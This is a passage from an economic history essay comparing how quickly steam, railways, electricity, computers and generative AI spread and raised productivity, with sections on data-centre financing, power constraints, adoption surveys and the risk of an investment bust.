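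They also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Those that increased their electricity use per worker the most had only slightly faster growth in output per worker (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match). Five years may be too short to see the gains from a new layout, and the Depression affected industries very differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a surge like the American one normally follows a delay.

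### Early gains hidden in national averages

A new technology can transform one district or industry long before it affects national figures, and in a Lancashire cotton town the Industrial Revolution would not have seemed late. Crafts and Woltjer report that between 1780 and 1860, modernised industries produced 29 percent of British output but 65 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP grew by 1.9 percent a year in cotton textiles and by 0.3 percent in the industries that had not modernised. Steam accounted for only part of the growth in the modernised industries.

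Small industries can improve quickly without raising national productivity much. American electricity suppliers raised their total factor productivity by 5 percent a year from 1899 to 1941, faster than any other industry, but accounted for only 5 percent of the national increase.

The factories near hydropower are the best evidence that averages can hide early gains. They pulled ahead of other factories at least a decade before national comparisons between industries showed a clear benefit. But local gains can overstate the national benefit, because a mill with cheap power may take business from a mill without it.

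Early local gains suggest that users could benefit soon after they had good access to the technology, but that most had to wait for that access. These gains therefore affect the explanation for the delay more than the estimate of its length. The national average is the right measure of when a technology changed life for most people, and by that measure the wait was long.

### Faster arrival in new countries

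Whether delays have become shorter depends on which delay we measure. A technology can reach a country sooner without spreading through it faster, and it can spread faster without raising output sooner.

There is strong evidence that newer technologies reach countries sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted new technologies 45 years after invention on average. In the 2008 version of their paper, the average was 47 years, and the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before digital technology.

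Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these dates from how use of each technology grew in each country. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then settles into a steadier trend. A country where growth is still fast but slowing sharply therefore probably started using the technology recently, while one where the trend is already steady probably started long ago. The method gave believable and reasonably precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs they tried.

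The improvement is probably smaller than it looks for the newest technologies. The data ended in 2003, and a country needed more than ten years of figures to be included. This excluded countries that started using the internet after about 1993. Since the study dates the internet to 1983, it could not record a lag much longer than ten years. The limit for railways was well over a century. The cutoff hardly affected older inventions, so it can't explain the trend among them. Some of that trend may reflect the opening of whole economies. A country that began to import modern machinery in 1900 would have been 75 years late for the railway but only 15 years late for the car.

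*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this research to 31 technologies. It estimates an average lag of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. But recent invention does not guarantee quick adoption. The lag was 56 years for solar power, measured from the first silicon cell in 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, measured from a 1973 prototype. The figure for electric cars may partly reflect the available statistics, which begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype.

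### Spread within a country

Poorer countries often use little of a technology even after it arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separately estimated when technologies arrived and how intensively they were then used, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries have been catching up on arrival dates, but the gap in intensity of use is wider for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. In their model, these patterns of arrival and use account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000.

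Fink and colleagues found signs that the newest technologies have reversed this trend. They estimate that the intensity of 4G is 35 percent higher in developing countries than in advanced ones. However, their mobile network data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who have no phone or can't afford a data plan. The result therefore shows that companies have built networks quickly, but not that use is widespread.

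The figures for the leading countries do not show each new technology reaching half adoption sooner than the last. Steam took 61 years from Watt's patent to provide half of Britain's combined steam and water power. Railways took 30 years to reach half of their 1914 mileage. Electric motors took 36 years to provide half of American factory power, and computers took about 43 years to reach half of American workers. The units differ too much to rank the four precisely.

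Older networks and other past investments can greatly speed up a new technology that uses them, but they can slow down one that has to replace them. Most American home users first reached the internet over existing telephone lines, while fast connections, which needed new local equipment, spread later. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology faster if they had already adopted its predecessors. Adoption was also faster in countries that had better-educated populations and in those more open to trade.

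### Speed of the economic effect

The fairest comparison of economic effects measures each technology in the same way and at the same age. The figures below are yearly contributions to labour productivity growth from roughly 20 to 40 years after first commercial use. Steam is counted from Watt's patent, and the railway figure comes from Crafts's earlier study.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points a year |
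|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| Railways, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| Computers, software and communications equipment, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |

By this test computing was by far the fastest, although its contribution came before the surge of 1995. Crafts and Woltjer's figure for computing is larger than the estimates from the 1990s partly because it includes communications equipment and productivity gains in the industries that made the machines. Those gains account for 0.36 of the 0.77 points.

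Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but rarely do the same for steam engines or electric motors, which makes computing's contribution look larger by comparison. Crafts and Woltjer doubt that a similar adjustment would bring electricity's contribution close to computing's. The ranking therefore seems safe, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

Crafts's 2021 paper also found a shorter lag for computing. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts thinks Western societies have become better at exploiting inventions because they have stronger science, spend more on research and have more sophisticated capital markets. If that is the main reason for the shorter lag, later technologies should also take effect sooner.

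The comparison only partly supports that view. Railways contributed more at the same age than electricity did half a century later, so the effects did not come faster each time. Computer prices also fell by about 22 percent a year between 1974 and 1995, while the cost of steam power barely changed for decades after Watt. Four technologies are too few to show whether society had become quicker to use inventions or whether microchips were an unusually good invention.

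## Artificial intelligence measured against the earlier cases

By the spring of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI at work to produce text, computer code or images. Technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the buildings and chips that run it. Yet nearly two-thirds of the companies in a McKinsey survey that year reported no effect on their operating profit. Of the four obstacles that slowed earlier technologies, a missing network (here, electricity supply) and the need to reorganise now look like the main ones for AI. Money was plentiful until the autumn of 2026, and most users have little old equipment to scrap.

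### Arguments for and against a long delay

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Researchers can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to test it on its own patients, train staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

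Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Trying a chatbot also costs far less than buying a personal computer did in the early 1980s. For a historical precedent, they rely on the long reorganisation of American factories around electric motors. That precedent is weaker than it was, because factories near hydropower turn out to have changed their mix of jobs and machines within about ten years.

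Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies this history to competition between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, even if another country leads in inventing it. The United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, while Germany's strength in chemicals did less for its wider economy. His argument is about which countries adopt a technology faster than others, so it could be right even if AI spreads quickly everywhere.

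The delay may be shorter for AI partly because people already own the equipment it needs. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. The report also credits the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI could speed up its own adoption. Skilled workers had to figure out how to apply earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, in each workplace. An AI model can help with that task, for example by helping a manager redesign an office.

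The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, so they have an interest in expecting fast adoption. But some of their findings support the case for slower adoption, because use of Claude was concentrated in rich countries and in a small number of tasks, as early use of older technologies had been.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to the way people use history in these debates. He argues that they respond to uncertainty by looking for a precedent and settle on a story whose unstated conclusion is reassuring. His examples are fascism, the Cold War and the Manhattan Project. He does not discuss factories or productivity, but the warning applies there too, because saying that "electricity took forty years" suggests that there is plenty of time to prepare. A comforting comparison can still be accurate, and one can test it by checking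 whether the causes of the earlier delays are present now.

### Paying for data centres

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, gives the most detailed estimate of the cost. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt costs about $41 billion. In the paper's main scenario, companies complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at that price. Spending on projects that open after 2032 brings the total for 2025 to 2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

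The table compares this with earlier American booms. It combines figures from the March draft and the September version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. The September figures also appear in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) and Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026).

| Average yearly investment as a share of GDP | March draft | September version |
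|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | – |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Telecommunications and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |

AI investment's lead over railroad investment grew from about a sixth to more than three-fifths in six months, mostly because the AI projection rose. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh has acknowledged that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and cars. The AI figure, however, includes computer chips, which play a similar role. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost. Without it, AI investment would average about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure.

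Actual spending is lower than the projected average. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. Epoch counts only spending within the United States and, for computers, only purchases above the earlier trend. Federal Reserve (2026) economists note that company totals are also imperfect, because they include investment unrelated to AI and because companies increasingly lease data centres instead of buying them.

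Spending in the earlier railway booms peaked at a higher share of GDP. American railroad spending reached nearly 5 percent of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), and British spending passed 7 percent in 1847. Eight years of spending at 3.63 percent would total 29 percent of one year's GDP, almost exactly what Britain put into railways between 1845 and 1850.

At first, technology companies paid for most of the data centres out of their profits. The five largest spenders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together invested over $400 billion in 2025, about four times as much as in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their investment to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash they earn from their operations. They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and loans to separate companies that own the buildings. Meta financed most of its $30 billion Hyperion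 data centre this way, even though the interest rate was at least one percentage point higher than on its own debt. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports that this will add more than $5 billion to the cost.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. But revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and the payments are spread over time. Like shareholders in the 1840s who owed further instalments on their shares, Anthropic has promised money it expects future growth to supply.

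Lenders became more cautious in the autumn. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays 7 percent on most of its debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. A few weak months do not establish a lasting shortage of finance. Finance would become a serious constraint if builders started to cancel data centres that already had paying customers.

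### The wait for power

AI needs very little new infrastructure at the user's end. In the fibre-optic boom around 2000, companies built long-distance cables before most homes had fast connections. Those connections now exist, but data centres and the electricity to run them are in short supply.

A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. The full 183 gigawatts would add roughly as much demand as all American homes have today. Data centres run almost continuously, so they have the high load factor Samuel Insull wanted from his customers. But they also draw power at the busiest hour of the year, which means the grid needs more power stations and lines to serve them.

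In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes access to power as the main constraint in many places, because permits and grid connections can take several years. In June, federal regulators approved a reform that aims to cut the wait for a connection to about 90 days. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, the reform will not speed up permits for long-distance lines or the construction of power stations.

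Many planned data centres will probably never open. EconoTimes reports that in the Brookings paper's scenario, developers never complete 227 gigawatts of projects, or 43 percent of the total. British companies failed to build a similar share of the railway mileage authorised in the 1840s. But the AI figure is an assumption in a model, and a developer may propose the same project in several places to see which gets power first.

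### Old software and new ways of working

Most office workers can use AI on the computers they already have, so money already invested in machinery is a small obstacle. Old software is a bigger obstacle. Since the 1960s, companies have kept outdated computer systems because rewriting their programs would cost too much.

AI has made some software rewrites much faster and cheaper. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of a programming tool into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub, a software company, rebuilt the program behind its coding assistant in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a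 team a year or two.

In the earlier example of the replacement rule, an owner kept an old plant that cost 90 a year to run because a new one would have cost 60 a year to run and 40 a year to buy. If AI cuts the purchase cost from 40 to 10 a year, the new plant costs 70 a year in total and the owner should switch at once. But switching is easiest for software companies, because their own engineers can judge whether the new program works. A bank would also have to move its records, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators.

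Reorganisation is harder to measure. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) collects the Census Bureau's figures on how many American businesses with employees use AI.

| Date | Businesses using AI | Question asked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | Used to produce goods or services |
| October 2025 | 10% | Used to produce goods or services |
| November 2025 | 17% | Used in any part of the business |
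| October 2026 | 24% | Used in any part of the business |

The jump from 10 to 17 percent in one month came mainly from the change in the survey question. But the share of businesses using AI rose another 7 percentage points over the next 11 months and is now about a quarter.

The gains from AI are spreading more slowly than its use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, no higher than in the previous survey. Reorganisation problems would produce such a gap between use and benefit, which resembles the experience of offices that bought computers in the 1980s. Competition could also explain it, because if competing firms all save money with AI and cut their prices, customers gain and profits stay the same. Some managers may also be unable to separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

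Appel and colleagues found more direct evidence of the obstacle. For complex work, a model needs the right background information, which may be scattered across old databases or known only to a few employees. Collecting it can require expensive changes to a firm's data and organisation. Price seemed to matter less. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude used it most for tasks that were relatively expensive to run, though the data include only firms that had already decided to pay. In contrast, expensive electricity slowed the adoption of electric motors.

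The same businesses delegated whole tasks to Claude in 77 percent of uses, compared with about half of uses on its chat service. Some firms are therefore building AI into their procedures, which is closer to putting a motor on each machine than to replacing the steam engine with one large motor and leaving the shafts in place.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Early steam engines spread slowly partly because they improved slowly. AI models are improving much faster, and their developers now use them in AI research.

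METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

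Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design chips. But unlike a steam engine, AI could itself propose a better design, run the tests and write up the results. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to depart from the older pattern, because it would remove the simplest cause of delay, which is that the technology is not yet good enough.

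Faster research helps an office less if it has not decided what it wants from AI. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and a clear test of success. Reorganising a hospital or an insurance company involves conflicting goals, people who may lose their jobs and rules that only a legislature can change. AI could still shorten parts of that work. SABRE took 11 years to become fully operational, and American Airlines spent much of that time on planning and programming. A similar project would now need far less programming time.

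### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang, who work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, tried to compare technologies at the same age. They identify up to three milestones for each technology: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. They count each technology's age from the first usable product, which they date to 1896 for electricity (the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo), 1977 for personal computers, 1995 for the internet and 2019 for generative AI (GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI).

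Measured from the start of each technology, AI adoption looks fast but not unprecedented. After about seven years, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI. The internet had reached 42 percent by 2001, six years after its start, while computers took 16 years to reach 46 percent.

The next table shows the results for other starting points. It adds the first link of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969, and an estimate, based on Devine's figures, that motors passed 45 percent of factory power in about 1916.

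| Level reached | Years from breakthrough | Years from first usable product | Years from mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, 45% of factory power | 34 (Pearl Street, 1882) | 20 (Niagara, 1896) | – |
| Computers, 46% of workers | 22 (microprocessor, 1971) | 16 (first mass-market PCs, 1977) | 12 (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Internet, 42% of workers | 32 (ARPANET, 1969) | 6 (commercial internet, 1995) | – |
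| Generative AI, 45% of workers | 13.5 (AlexNet, 2012) | 7 (GPT-2, 2019) | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AlexNet was an image-recognition program whose success in a 2012 contest drew many researchers to the methods behind today's AI. AI spread faster than computers and motors whichever column is used. Whether it also spread faster than the internet depends on whether the count starts from GPT-2. Counted from ChatGPT, AI took about half as long as the internet to reach a similar level of adoption.

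GPT-2 is a questionable choice for generative AI's first usable product, because OpenAI released it for research and did not sell it. The Pearl Street station had paying customers in 1883, yet the paper classes it only as a breakthrough. If the paper dated both technologies from their first paying customers, electricity would start about 13 years earlier and generative AI at least a year later. The paper's milestones therefore make AI look more like its predecessors than a consistent rule would.

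Esposito and Zhang also conclude that the gap between breakthrough and usable product has shortened, from 14 years for electricity to six for both computing and AI. The figure for AI again depends on treating GPT-2 as the first usable product. Using ChatGPT instead makes the gap ten years, longer than for computing.

The figures for chatbots and motors measure different things, whichever dates are chosen. A worker who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user, while the figure for motors measures the capacity to drive machinery. Elapsed time is therefore a good guide to how quickly people tried each technology, but a poor guide to how much work they did with it.

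### Whether investors will profit

A technology can change the economy and still lose money for its investors, as British railways did. According to Brown's account of the Brookings research, AI infrastructure would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year within six years, or roughly 9 percent of GDP, to earn a 10 percent return. In the 1840s, British share prices implied railway revenue of 6 to 10 percent of GDP, but the railways earned far less.

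AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a railway line. A 200-megawatt data centre costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment. If this equipment lasts 5 years and the rest lasts 25, the data centre must earn about $2.0 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff, to return 10 percent. If everything lasted 25 years, the $2.0 billion would fall to $1.1 billion.

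*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 booms, and roughly three in four ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. The count includes only technologies that needed a physical build-out, such as bicycles in the 1890s and nuclear power in the 1970s, so the result does not apply to technologies that spread without new factories or networks. AI meets the condition because it needs data centres.

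*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites an older study that found bubbles in 37 of 51 innovations, or 73 percent. The two samples probably share many famous inventions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both suggest that a fall in AI shares is more likely than not, but neither shows when it would happen.

Unlike many past booms that ended in busts, AI has paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year, to about 2.7 times its current level. That is fast, but Anthropic has recently grown much faster. Van Nieuwerburgh still expects companies to build too much and prices to collapse, as in other property booms.

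A crash in AI investment would leave less behind than the railway crash did. Britain's loss-making lines carried trains for decades, and American companies eventually used much of the spare fibre-optic cable from the telecoms boom. The buildings and power lines built for AI would remain useful, but most of the money goes into chips that may be outdated within a few years.

### When productivity will rise

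Building data centres adds to GDP immediately. Investment in computing equipment, software, research and data centres accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as cited in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* (Lu, 2026). This spending does not show that the technology's users have become more productive.

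Federal Reserve economists observe that heavy investment typically precedes measurable productivity gains from general-purpose technologies. Failed booms also involve heavy early investment, so it does not prove that gains are coming. Official figures may also miss some early progress, which is the measurement problem that the productivity J-curve describes.

Lu, a senior adviser at the investment firm KKR, expects the gains from artificial intelligence to take decades, arguing that fifty years of digital innovation brought wide adoption without higher productivity. But American productivity grew much faster in the decade after 1995 than before, and computers were a large part of the reason.

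The timing of AI's effect on productivity depends more on how much of their work people do with it than on how many people have tried it. If AI assists with 3.5 percent of working hours and saves a quarter of that time, it frees less than 1 percent of all hours. If it assisted with 20 percent of hours, saving the same share would free 5 percent. Spread over five years, that would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, close to the acceleration after 1995.

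Investors seem to expect AI to raise economic growth soon. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate how much growth would justify current spending. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Even the lowest figure would be large compared with the effects of steam or electricity. But investment reflects what companies hope will happen, and British investors were just as willing to spend on railways in 1846.

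### When work will change

Jobs can change before national productivity does. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 16 percent relative to other workers, according to a 2025 study that Esposito and Zhang cite. By August 2026, the gap was 20 percent, according to a tracker using the same method. Danish records show no such effect on workers in general. Researchers could rule out changes of more than 2 percent in workers' earnings or hours two years after those workers adopted AI.

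Esposito and Zhang looked for job losses across 72 American industries between late 2022 and early 2026. Existing workplaces in industries more exposed to AI lost slightly more jobs, but the difference was well within the range of chance. New workplaces in those industries created no more jobs than those in less exposed industries. Other studies they cite found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in the industries where AI is most helpful to founders, so AI may be affecting the number of new businesses before it affects company payrolls.

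In their economic model, if AI suddenly made computing 50 percent more efficient for its users, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent, which statisticians would certainly have noticed. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than 0.23 percent. The payroll figures therefore rule out the sudden change, but they are consistent with either a gradual one or no effect.

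Longer-term forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether employers would have adopted it, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about whole occupations instead of tasks. The gap is therefore poor evidence of how long employers will take to adopt AI, although Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, explain the later date partly by the time it takes to put AI to use.
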